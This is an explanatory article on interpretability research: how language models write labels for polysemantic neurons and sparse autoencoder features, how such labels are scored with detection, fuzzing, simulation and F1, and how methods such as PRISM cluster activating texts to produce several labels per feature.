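# One label or several for neural features that respond to unrelated concepts

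## How features get labels, and why some respond to unrelated things

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers in the field often give a unit inside a network a label, which is a short description in ordinary language of what the unit responds to, such as "legal terms" or "words beginning with w". Since 2023 they have used language models to write labels in bulk, because a large network contains far more units than people could examine. This works well for a unit that responds to one thing, but many units respond to several unrelated things, and a single short description of such a unit is either incomplete or too vague to use. Researchers have proposed remedies that change either the label or the unit itself.

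### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers. Part of each layer multiplies this list by learned weights, then applies a simple function to each resulting number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each position in the resulting list is a neuron, and its value for a given token is the neuron's activation. The smallest GPT-2 model, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, there is some reason to expect each one to have its own meaning.

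A neuron that activates strongly on the word "blue" and barely on anything else would be easy to label, but many neurons respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to two or more concepts with no shared meaning, and monosemantic if it responds to only one concept.

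Researchers can also read units that the original network does not contain. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which they train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used, an encoder takes the list of activations *x* for one token and computes

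c = ReLU(Mx + b)

and a decoder rebuilds the activations from the result:

x̂ = Mᵀc

Here *M* is a grid of learned weights with one row for each dictionary item, and *b* is a list of learned offsets. Each entry of *c* is the amount of one dictionary item that goes into the rebuilt list x̂. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sum of the entries of *c* multiplied by a constant α, so every item in use raises the loss and most entries end up at zero. A count of the nonzero entries would express the aim more directly, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, so gradient-based training could not use it. Cunningham and colleagues also hold every row of *M* at a fixed length. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty just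 by shrinking the entries of *c* and lengthening the rows to match.

The word "feature" covers both kinds of unit. A feature is a single number computed inside a network whose value researchers can read for any input, whether it is a neuron's activation or one entry of *c*. (Many papers in the field use the same word for the concept in the text, which causes a good deal of confusion.)

An SAE's dictionary can be much larger than the layer it describes. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They hoped that the extra features would let each concept have its own. SAE features tend to be easier to describe than neurons, though some are still polysemantic. Cunningham and colleagues found that SAE features had a large advantage over units chosen in other ways in the early layers, but almost none in the last layer.

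### The labelling procedure

Training an SAE yields thousands or millions of numbered features without names. Bricken and colleagues list several uses for features, including monitoring a model for a particular concept and changing its behaviour by turning a feature up or down. Both require knowing which feature to use. Researchers used to work out what a neuron responded to by reading the texts that activated it, which is slow even for a few hundred neurons.

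The automated procedure dates from May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the steps. Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL over 50,000 texts, recorded each neuron's activation on every token, and kept the 20 texts with the highest activations for each neuron. GPT-4 then read those texts, with the activations marked, and wrote a short label. The model that writes the label is called the explainer.

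To test the label, the team gave it to another language model, the judge, which Bills and colleagues called the simulator. The judge had to predict from the label alone how active the neuron would be on each token of a text. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and near 0 if the label doesn't help.

The choice of texts for this test matters a great deal because a neuron is inactive on most text, so a random sample may contain hardly any activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random texts and the neuron's most activating ones. Another reason for the mixture, according to Atkinson and Feucht, is that a polysemantic neuron may have no simple correct label, and the mixed test shows how well the method would do if that problem were already solved. In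 the mixed test, however, a neuron's weaker responses, where other concepts may turn up, count for little in the score.

The team labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. In a summary with the same title, OpenAI counted just over 1,000 labels that scored at least 0.8. It also said that some neurons, including polysemantic ones, might be impossible to describe with a short label.

The basic procedure has stayed the same, but its details have changed. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) collect the activations of SAE features over 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, they show 40 snippets in which it is active, each 32 tokens long, to the explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B. One feature is active in snippets such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the explainer's label describes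 prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often with a sense of return or reversal.

Paulo and colleagues give their judge a simpler task than Bills and colleagues did in 2023. Given a label and a set of texts, the judge predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in each text. This method, called detection scoring, rates a label by how well those predictions separate texts that activate the feature from texts that do not. They argue that a yes-or-no answer captures most of what there is to predict, since an SAE feature is at zero nearly all the time. They also show the explainer texts that activate the feature to varying degrees, whereas Bills and colleagues showed it only the top 20. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million features this way costs about $200, so cost is no longer much of an obstacle, though a feature may still not have one accurate label.

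### Superposition

The leading account of polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction (a particular combination of neurons) instead of its own neuron. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another. Any further concepts have to overlap with existing ones, so the presence of one disturbs the readings of others. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this interference and argue that it does little harm when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

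They tested the idea on very small networks that had to squeeze a list of concept strengths into a shorter list and then recover the original. Take three concepts and only two numbers to store them in. If the three are equally important and equally sparse, the best arrangement places them at the corners of an equilateral triangle. One way of turning the triangle gives these values:

| Concept present | First number | Second number |
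|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Poetry | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Korean text | −1 | 0 |

To recover a concept, the network multiplies each number in the stored pair by the matching number in the concept's own pair and adds the products. A text about dice gives 1 for dice, −0.5 for poetry and −0.5 for Korean text. ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, which leaves exactly the right answer. For a text about both dice and poetry, the network stores the sum of their pairs, (1, 0), and recovers each of the two concepts at 0.5, half its true strength. The arrangement works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

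Suppose a researcher looks only at the first number. It rises by the same amount for dice and for poetry, so no single description of it would make sense. The network can still distinguish the two concepts because the second number differs between them.

Elhage and colleagues found that networks trained on concepts that were nearly always present represented only as many concepts as they had dimensions. When the concepts appeared less often, the networks represented more of them than they had dimensions. Networks without the ReLU step never did this because they could not filter out the interference between concepts.

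The evidence from full language models is less direct. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, they found neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases, while a combination of several such neurons picked out one phrase, such as "social security", quite cleanly. Fixed phrases are well suited to this kind of storage because "social security" and "prime factors", for example, cannot both end on the same token, so the half-strength error in the triangle never arises.

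Bills and colleagues searched one layer of GPT-2 XL for directions that GPT-4 could label well. The directions they found scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some of that gap was inevitable because the search optimised the same score used in the comparison. Still, a gap this large suggests that the neurons were a poor choice of unit to label.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis about large models. The existence of polysemantic neurons does not prove it, as a small example from Bricken and colleagues shows. A network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must represent four equally common concepts, A to D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron is on for A alone, the network predicts the next token perfectly after A but otherwise assigns equal probability to three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3,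 or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although nothing is in superposition.

The neuron responds to A and B whatever the cause, so the cause doesn't affect the label, but it matters a lot to anyone looking for a better unit. Under superposition, the concepts have separate directions that an SAE might recover. In the one-neuron network, the activation is identical for A and B, so no rewriting of that layer could separate them.

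### Unrelated concepts and related ones

A feature can respond to several things without being polysemantic. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons. They call it faceted because these things share a meaning, so a single label ("cutlery") covers them. No such label covers a neuron that responds to dice and poetry. But people have to decide what counts as a shared meaning, and with some ingenuity they can link almost any two things. Gurnee and colleagues conceded that their definition was "subjective" and left a formal one to future work. Barez and colleagues' 2026 definition of a polysemantic neuron requires two "distinct" concepts and evidence that the neuron influences the model's behaviour on both, but someone still has to judge which concepts are distinct.

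Ambiguous words make the judgement harder. A neuron that is active on "bank" for both a lender and a riverside looks polysemantic if we go by meaning, yet the label "the word 'bank'" describes it completely. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how common this is. They took 407 words with clearly different senses and compared a model's neuron activations across pairs of sentences. In all nine models tested, the same word in two different senses produced more similar activations than two different words with the same sense. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the same sense. In GPT-2, the effect shrank in deeper layers.

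They found the same thing in SAEs, where between 18% and 36% of the features active on these words responded about equally to both senses. That range probably overstates how many features detect particular words. A feature for nouns in general would also respond equally to "bank" as a lender and "bank" as a riverside. One of the features they single out is active on 47.5% of all inputs and on 232 different ambiguous words, so it is unlikely to be a detector for any one of them. Still, some features that seem to mix unrelated concepts have a good single label if the explainer describes the spelling.

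Some features may also look mixed only because people have no word for what they track. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and they allow that a network may use concepts with no natural human description. In practice, such a feature is hard to tell from a polysemantic one, since in both cases a reader has a list of examples and no name for them.

When a feature seems polysemantic, researchers can still force one label onto it, as the standard procedure does by default. One of the first five SAE features that Cunningham and colleagues list has a label that names the number 5 and adds that personal names and some nouns activate the feature more weakly. Its score, 0.57, is the highest of the five. Researchers can also write a separate label for each concept, as *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) does, or split the feature itself. In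 *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) trace which parts of the network drive a neuron for each concept and treat each pathway as a separate "virtual" neuron. A final option is to leave the feature unlabeled, which avoids a misleading description but leaves that part of the network unexplained.

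## What goes wrong when one label must cover several concepts

The standard procedure asks the explainer for one short label per feature, however many concepts the feature responds to. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and on mentions of Los Angeles. If the explainer writes "Socrates", the label leaves out Los Angeles. If it writes "proper names", the label covers both concepts but also many texts on which the feature is inactive. If it writes "Socrates or Los Angeles", the label is correct, but it is two labels joined by "or".

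### Partial, over-broad and combined labels

Which label the explainer writes depends a good deal on the texts it reads. If all the most strongly activating texts mention Socrates, an explainer that reads only those has no way of knowing about Los Angeles. Paulo and colleagues give a real case, an SAE feature that they labelled twice. When the explainer read only the top texts, it described buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. When it read texts from the whole range of activation, its label also took in "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". The narrow label had a detection accuracy of 0.74 and the wider one 0.93. (Most of these words begin with "buff", so a label about spelling might have done the job without a list.)

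Giving the explainer a wider range of texts can also make a label worse. Another feature in the same paper responds to food, often leftovers, and the label based on its top texts had an accuracy of 0.89. The label based on texts from the whole range left out food and described words that come before or after prepositions, articles and expressions of possession or quantity. Its accuracy was 0.54, compared with about 0.50 for guessing. On average, though, Paulo and colleagues got better scores from the wider samples.

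An over-broad label can sound specific. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features and their labels, describes one feature as responding to web development instructions. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that texts written to fit this label did not activate the feature at all. A better label named Dart, a programming language, and some of the objects in Dart code. People use Dart for web development, so the original label was not exactly false, but it also covered a lot of code unrelated to the feature.

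Researchers tend to discourage combined labels. Paulo and colleagues' instructions to the explainer include the line "Do not make lists of possible interpretations." *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) took the opposite approach and built labels for neurons in image networks by joining concepts with "or". It scored them by overlap, which is the area where the neuron is active and the concept is present, divided by the area where at least one of these is true. For one neuron, "indoor greenhouse" had an overlap of 0.098, and "indoor greenhouse, greenhouse or vegetable garden" had 0.130. All three are places full of plants, so a longer list can raise the score of a neuron that is merely faceted, and a higher score doesn't prove that the neuron is polysemantic.

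A combined label also gets only one score for all its parts. "Socrates, Los Angeles or falconry" would score the same as "Socrates or Los Angeles" unless some test texts were about falconry.

### Precision and recall

To compare the labels, suppose that 100 texts activate the feature, 60 mentioning Socrates and 40 mentioning Los Angeles, and that another 100 texts do not activate it. Paulo and colleagues use the same numbers of texts, with ten activating texts from each tenth of the activation range. Suppose also that the judge never misreads a text, so every error comes from the label.

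With the label "Socrates", the judge picks out the 60 Socrates texts, misses the 40 Los Angeles texts and correctly rejects all 100 inactive texts. Its accuracy is the share of all 200 texts that it gets right:

(60 + 100) / 200 = 0.80

Accuracy does not distinguish between the two kinds of error, so researchers also use precision and recall. Precision is the share of the judge's picks that really activate the feature, here 60/60 = 1.00. Recall is the share of activating texts that the judge picks out, here 60/100 = 0.60. A partial label therefore has high precision and low recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low. In terms of counts, it is

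F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

For "Socrates", this gives 120 / (120 + 40 + 0) = 0.75.

With the label "proper names", the judge picks out all 100 activating texts, so recall is 1.00. If the inactive texts are a random sample and 10 of them contain a name, precision is 100/110 = 0.91 and F1 is 200 / (200 + 0 + 10) = 0.95. Close negatives are inactive texts that resemble the activating ones, such as passages about Plato or San Diego. If they replace the random sample and 80 of them contain a name, precision falls to 100/180 = 0.56 and F1 to 200 / (200 + 0 + 80) = 0.71.

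| Label | Inactive texts | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Socrates" | Random or close | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| "Proper names" | Random | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "Proper names" | Close | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| "Socrates or Los Angeles" | Random or close | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The label "proper names" scores far better than "Socrates" when tested against random texts, but slightly worse when tested against close negatives. Anyone who used random texts to choose between the two would pick the label that gives almost no information about the feature.

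With an accuracy of 0.80, a label could easily seem good even though it misses two fifths of a feature's activating texts. Paulo and colleagues' median detection score was 0.74 for a large SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B model. The comparison is rough because their judge made mistakes, unlike the perfect judge in the example.

### Finding texts that expose an over-broad label

Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random inactive texts make a weak test. Most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, and a random text will rarely contain the word that activates a particular feature. The test therefore cannot show whether the feature responds to that word everywhere or only in certain contexts. To address this, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, search for inactive sentences that resemble the activating ones.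 Another remedy is to use texts that activate a similar feature but not the one under test. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports separate scores for up to 50 random inactive texts per feature and up to 50 on which a feature with a similar dictionary item is active.

It is hard to say how many real labels are too broad. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) checked this informally by asking language models to turn some of their labels into regular expressions, which are exact search patterns, and comparing the matches with the features' real activity. About half the labels were almost perfect, with an F1 of at least 0.995, and the others were too broad to varying degrees. This check suits labels about particular words or punctuation marks, which were common among their most predictive features,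 but it would be much harder to apply to a label such as "sarcasm".

Dugan and colleagues also describe a case in which close negatives would not help. Suppose a feature is active on "Tom" only after "Hello", and every "Tom" in the dataset follows "Hello". The label "the word Tom" then gets a perfect score because no text in the dataset shows that it is too broad. Someone would have to write new texts to discover the error.

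Differences between languages can hide the same problem. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) studied features of Gemma 3 27B that had labels describing a text's content and were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These features failed to respond to the same sentence in Serbian up to four times as often as to an English rewording. The exact ratio partly reflects Karne's selection of features that were already active on the English original. Serbian is written in two alphabets, and the features missed Cyrillic text up to 1.35 times as often as the same text in Latin letters. A label such as "violent content" might therefore be accurate for English but too broad for a model used in many languages.

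### Detection, fuzzing and simulation

The calculations above use detection scoring, which does not require the judge to identify which word activated the feature. A label such as "ancient Athens" might therefore score almost as well as "Socrates" on the Socrates texts, even if the feature responds only to the name.

Fuzzing tests the label word by word. The judge sees activating texts with some words marked and decides whether the marked words fit the label. In some texts the marked words are the ones that activate the feature, and in others they are not. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo works, described one version in 2024. The team took seven activating texts from each tenth of a feature's activation range, then marked the activating words in five of them and randomly chosen inactive words in the other two.

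A judge given the label "Socrates" would reject every text with "Los Angeles" marked, so fuzzing lowers the score of a partial label much as detection does. The label "proper names" would lose little of its score. The judge would accept both "Socrates" and "Los Angeles", and it would correctly reject most of the wrong marks because a randomly chosen word is much more likely to be "because" than "Plato". EleutherAI suggested a harder test that replaces the activating word with a similar one that does not activate the feature. But when the team inspected some results by hand, they found that even on the easier test the judge had failed badly at recognising the wrongly marked texts.

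Simulation scoring is the token-by-token correlation test that Bills and colleagues introduced. It can hide a partial label if one concept activates the feature less strongly than the other. To keep the arithmetic short, give each of the 200 texts a single activation value and let the judge, with the label "Socrates", predict 1 for Socrates texts and 0 for everything else. If Socrates and Los Angeles activate the feature equally, the correlation is 0.65. Now suppose that the feature's value is 10 on Socrates texts, 2 on Los Angeles texts and 0 on the rest. The correlation is the covariance of the real and predicted values divided by the product of their standard deviations:

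1.98 / (4.386 × 0.458) ≈ 0.99

The label still misses 40 of the 100 activating texts, but their activation values are now so low that missing them matters very little. Detection scoring counts every activating text equally, so F1 stays at 0.75.

Simulation can also give high scores to labels that are too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". With the label "the word stop", the judge would predict activity on every "stop", and its predictions could still correlate highly with the feature's actual activity.

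The three methods often disagree. Across 800 labels, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation scores, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. A label for URLs containing query parameters (the part of a web address that passes on specific requests) scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the judge could recognise a marked URL but not predict which parts of it would activate the feature. A label for verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because verbs like "is" appear in all kinds of text and the label did not narrow down the context. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one method, and the cost is modest. They estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B costs about $590 for detection, $680 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

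A fourth option is to ask a language model to write new texts that fit the label and then check whether they activate the feature. The *SAEExplainer* comparison exposed the web development label this way, but the method does little to expose partial labels. With the label "Socrates", every new text would mention Socrates and activate the feature, so the test would not reveal that the feature also responds to Los Angeles.

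None of these scores shows what caused a failure. *DECODE* (2026) points out that a low score may mean the feature has no coherent pattern or the explainer missed the pattern. The Socrates label's recall of 0.60 shows that it misses 40 texts, but those texts could all concern one other concept or 40 different things.

### Rare activations and misleading accuracy

Testing a label on a random sample of ordinary text, with no deliberate mix of active and inactive examples, can fail because SAE features are active so rarely. Zhang and Wang's imaginary feature is active on about 0.01% of tokens, so a random sample of 1,000 tokens would contain no active token about 90% of the time (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905). In such a sample, a judge with the label "Socrates" predicts no activity anywhere and is right every time, so the label gets an accuracy of 1.00. The label "falconry" would do just as well if the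 sample contained no falconry. F1 would be 0/0, which at least makes it obvious that the test has failed.

A larger sample fixes this for F1 but not for accuracy. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 random texts activate the feature, with the same 60 to 40 split between Socrates and Los Angeles. The label "Socrates" misses 40 of them and has an accuracy of 0.9996. The label "falconry" misses all 100, but its accuracy is still 0.999 if no text mentions falconry. Accuracy hardly depends on whether the label is right, because so few of the texts activate the feature.

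Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 ways of scoring labels can detect labels that are too narrow or too broad. They took concepts that matched a neuron well and changed which inputs counted as examples. They removed about half of the examples at random to imitate a label that is too narrow, and added about as many false examples as there were true ones to imitate one that is too broad. They count a label that names only one of a polysemantic neuron's concepts as too narrow. A useful score should fall in both cases. In experiments on vision and language models, accuracy fell noticeably for only 24% of neurons when the concept became too narrow and for 70% when it became too broad. F1 fell for 94% and almost 100%, respectively. Only five of the 18 scores passed both tests, including F1, overlap and ordinary correlation.

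Correlation passed only when the inputs were a uniform random sample. When half the inputs were the neuron's most activating ones, as in the mixture that Bills and colleagues used, the correlation fell for only about 60% of neurons in the test of broad labels. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains an earlier result from *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), which tested whether neurons in GPT-2 XL were active on all the texts that fitted their labels and on no others. Even the labels to which Bills and colleagues' method gave the highest confidence scores had high error rates.

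Even with a better measure, the choice of texts matters. In the balanced sample of 200 texts, "proper names" had an F1 of 0.95 when 10% of the inactive texts contained a name. If the same percentage applies in the larger sample, the judge picks out all 100 activating texts along with 9,990 of the 99,900 inactive ones. Precision is then 100/10,090, or about 1%, and F1 is 0.02. The balanced sample was a reasonable test of whether the label could help separate equal numbers of activating and inactive texts. But if someone used the label to find this feature's activity in ordinary text, about 99 of every 100 texts they picked out would not activate the feature.

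### Many features with one label

Broad labels can also hide differences between features. If one feature responds to Socrates and Los Angeles and another to Plato and Chicago, both could get the label "proper names". In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) calls it descriptive collision when several features share a label. This is the reverse of polysemanticity, where one feature has several meanings, and it can affect monosemantic features too. For example, one feature may respond only to one kind of plural noun and another only to a different kind, yet both may have the label "plural nouns".

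McCann measured how often features share a label in a public collection of 722 SAE features from two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Researchers had labeled the features by hand, using only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features shared their label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 features. Identifying one feature among 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. The labels provide 6.65 bits on average, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven features.

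These figures probably overstate the problem for SAE features in general. Nearly all the most common labels in the collection concern singular and plural forms, gender or verbs, and features from such a narrow range are more likely to share labels than randomly selected ones. Some of the sharing may also be harmless, as McCann concedes, because a network may represent the same concept in several layers. But the count misses some overlap because it treats "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as different labels.

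The collection also contains some evidence that short labels leave things out. The researchers added notes to 70 features, and 39 of those notes qualified the main label with words such as "mostly", "sometimes" or "except". One note limited a "plural nouns" feature to algebra contexts. These notes show that people who knew the features well sometimes found a short label inadequate, and a system that keeps only the label would lose their corrections. The notes cannot show how common incomplete labels are, because people are more likely to add a note when a label needs qualifying.

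Detection scoring cannot reveal a collision because it tests one feature at a time. McCann proves that two features with the same label get the same score if they are active on exactly the same test texts. McCann acknowledges that the proof is simple and its condition strict. If two features were active on the same texts everywhere, not just in the test set, giving them the same label would be reasonable. The practical concern is features that overlap a lot but not completely. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports difficulty telling apart features with similar themes in SAEs for Llama 3.1.

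McCann proposes a discrimination score to test whether a label fits its own feature better than similar ones. For each feature, the method finds the features whose activity overlaps with it most. It then pairs a text that activates only the original feature with one that activates only a similar feature. The judge reads the original feature's label and rates how likely each text is to activate that feature. The score is the share of pairs in which the right text gets the higher rating, so guessing gives about 0.5. With eight similar features and four pairs for each, McCann estimates that the method needs roughly 32 times as much compute as detection scoring.

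If the similar feature in the example is the one for Plato and Chicago, "proper names" fits every text in every pair and would score about 0.5. This exposes the weakness that random inactive texts had hidden. "Socrates" would pick out the right text in every pair with a Socrates text, or 60% of them, and in about half of the rest by chance, for a score of 0.80. The discrimination score therefore detects the over-broad label but could still miss a partial one.

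McCann also suggests a correction that takes less compute: dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This would divide the score of every "plural nouns" label by 101, however well the label described its feature. An explainer could also avoid the penalty by changing a word or two, since only identical labels count as shared.

McCann tested neither correction with a judge, and all the evidence comes from labels that people wrote. McCann expects labels from language models to collide even more often, because explainers see fewer examples and tend to write short, general phrases, but did not measure this.

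## Finding several concepts by grouping the inputs that activate a feature

If a feature activates on texts about Socrates and texts about Los Angeles, an explainer that reads them all in one batch has to choose between a partial label, an over-broad one and a list. Sorting the texts first makes the task easier, because the explainer can then label each group separately. Several methods sort the texts with a clustering algorithm, which groups items by similarity. These methods differ in their criteria for similarity and in how they set the number of groups, and both choices affect whether a feature looks polysemantic.

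### PRISM's three steps

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* applies this idea to neurons and SAE features in language models. PRISM first runs the model on 512-token excerpts of web text and averages the feature's activation over each excerpt. It then ranks the excerpts by this average and takes 1,000 evenly spaced ones from the top 1%.

A second model then turns each excerpt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The k-means algorithm sorts the 1,000 embeddings into *k* groups, where the researcher chooses *k* beforehand. It starts with *k* centre points and assigns each embedding to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The PRISM team set *k* to 5 for every feature.

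In the last step, the explainer (Gemini 1.5 Pro) labels each group. It reads the group's 20 excerpts with the highest average activation, with the most active tokens in square brackets, and writes a short label for what they have in common. This gives the feature a set of five labels. The team also tried smaller explainers, but these wrote poor or generic labels.

The explainer's instructions are to look for an overarching concept and not to quote words from the texts. These instructions discourage lists, but also the right label for a feature that detects a particular word or spelling, such as the "buff" feature. The explainer did not always follow these instructions. One of its labels for an SAE feature in GPT-2 Small describes the letters "ib" or "ibr" inside a name.

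OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM gave it several labels, including quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. The PRISM team argue that single labels create an "illusion of monosemanticity", and this neuron is their leading example. However, the three labels may be less distinct than they sound. The phrase "a week" contains both an indefinite article and a time period, and a neuron that detected only the article could be active in texts of all three kinds.

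### Sampling below the strongest activations

PRISM spaces its sample through the top 1% of excerpts because the strongest ones may all be about the same concept. Suppose a corpus has 10 million excerpts, and the top 1% consists of 60,000 that mention Socrates and 40,000 that mention Los Angeles. If every Socrates excerpt activates the feature more strongly than any Los Angeles excerpt, then reading the top 50,000 instead of the top 20 would still turn up only Socrates. PRISM takes one excerpt from every 100 in the top 1%, which gives it about 600 on Socrates and 400 on Los Angeles.

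Wide sampling helps only if the clustering separates the two concepts. The explainer reads just the 20 strongest excerpts in each group, so if k-means put both concepts in the same group, the label would leave out Los Angeles again. PRISM can also miss a rare concept. If the concept accounts for one in a thousand of the excerpts in the top 1%, PRISM's sample will contain about one example of it, too few to form a group.

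Averaging over 512 tokens also affects which texts rank highest. An excerpt that mentions Socrates once, with an activation of 10, has an average of 10/512, or about 0.02. An excerpt that mentions Los Angeles ten times, with an activation of 2 each time, has an average of 20/512, or about 0.04, and ranks higher. The ranking favours texts that keep the feature active throughout, so it may miss a concept that activates the feature strongly but only briefly in each text.

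The top 1% is a narrow range. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the team tried sampling from each quarter of the ranking instead. Labels from the top quarter were about as accurate as those from the top 1%, while labels from the bottom quarter were hardly better than labels for groups of random sentences. PRISM could apparently sample much more widely without writing worse labels, but the experiment does not show whether it would find more concepts.

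PRISM takes about nine minutes per feature on one Nvidia A100 GPU, including sampling, clustering and generating the five labels. At that rate, labelling the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL would take more than five years on a single GPU. A large project could probably save time by recording many features' activations in one pass over the corpus, but PRISM would still cost far more than the standard procedure, which Paulo and colleagues put at about $200 for a million features. The PRISM team labelled about 60 features in each of four models.

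### Measuring how different the labels are

Five labels do not necessarily mean five concepts. PRISM therefore embeds the labels as well and computes the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for embeddings at right angles. For embeddings of length 1, it is the sum of the products of matching numbers. Real embeddings have many more numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If "Greek philosophers" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and "ancient thinkers" has (0.8, 0.6), their similarity is

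0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96

If "Californian cities" has the embedding (0.8, −0.6), its similarity to "Greek philosophers" is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

The average over all ten pairs of labels is the feature's polysemanticity score. The name is confusing, because a low score means that the feature is probably polysemantic and a high one that it is probably monosemantic. (The paper itself has this the wrong way round in one sentence.)

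Suppose two labels for the same concept always have a similarity of 0.9, and two labels for different concepts always have a similarity of 0.2. The score then depends on how the five labels divide among the concepts.

| Concepts | Labels for each concept | Pairs with the same concept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 4 and 1 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 3 and 2 | 4 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 3, 1 and 1 | 3 | 0.41 |
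| 3 | 2, 2 and 1 | 2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 1 each | 0 | 0.20 |

The two features with two concepts get different scores, and one of them scores closer to a feature with three concepts than to the other two-concept feature. The difference comes from k-means, which may split a common or varied concept into several groups but keep a compact one in a single group. The score therefore roughly measures how varied the labels are and is not a count of concepts.

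The score also depends on the labels being right. As a check, the team gave each feature five random labels from other features and recalculated the scores. In most of the models, the real labels were clearly more similar to one another than the random ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores for real labels were low in every layer tested and often close to the random level. The team attributes this to Llama's neurons responding to more varied concepts. The labels may instead be mostly noise, since an explainer has to produce a label even when it finds no pattern in a group, and five such labels will have little in common. The accuracy results give this second explanation some support, because Llama's labels, averaged over all five, were barely better than chance at describing texts that activate the neuron.

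High scores also call for caution. SAE features for Gemma 2 had the most similar labels of any group tested. This could be because SAEs separate concepts well, but five labels can also be similar because they share a mistake.

The comparison with human judgement covered only six features. Without seeing PRISM's labels, one of the paper's co-authors labelled each feature's five groups and rated how closely the groups were related on a scale from 0 to 1. The team reports a high correlation between these ratings and PRISM's scores. For one neuron, both the co-author and the explainer mentioned special occasions and US presidents, but the co-author also wrote "separation" and "encryption" where the explainer wrote "recollection" and "personal experiences".

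The comparison covers only six features and uses one annotator from the team, so it cannot establish much. The annotator saw the same groups as the explainer, with the same tokens marked. Their agreement suggests that the explainer summarised the groups sensibly, but they could still agree if k-means had formed the wrong groups.

### Choosing the number of groups

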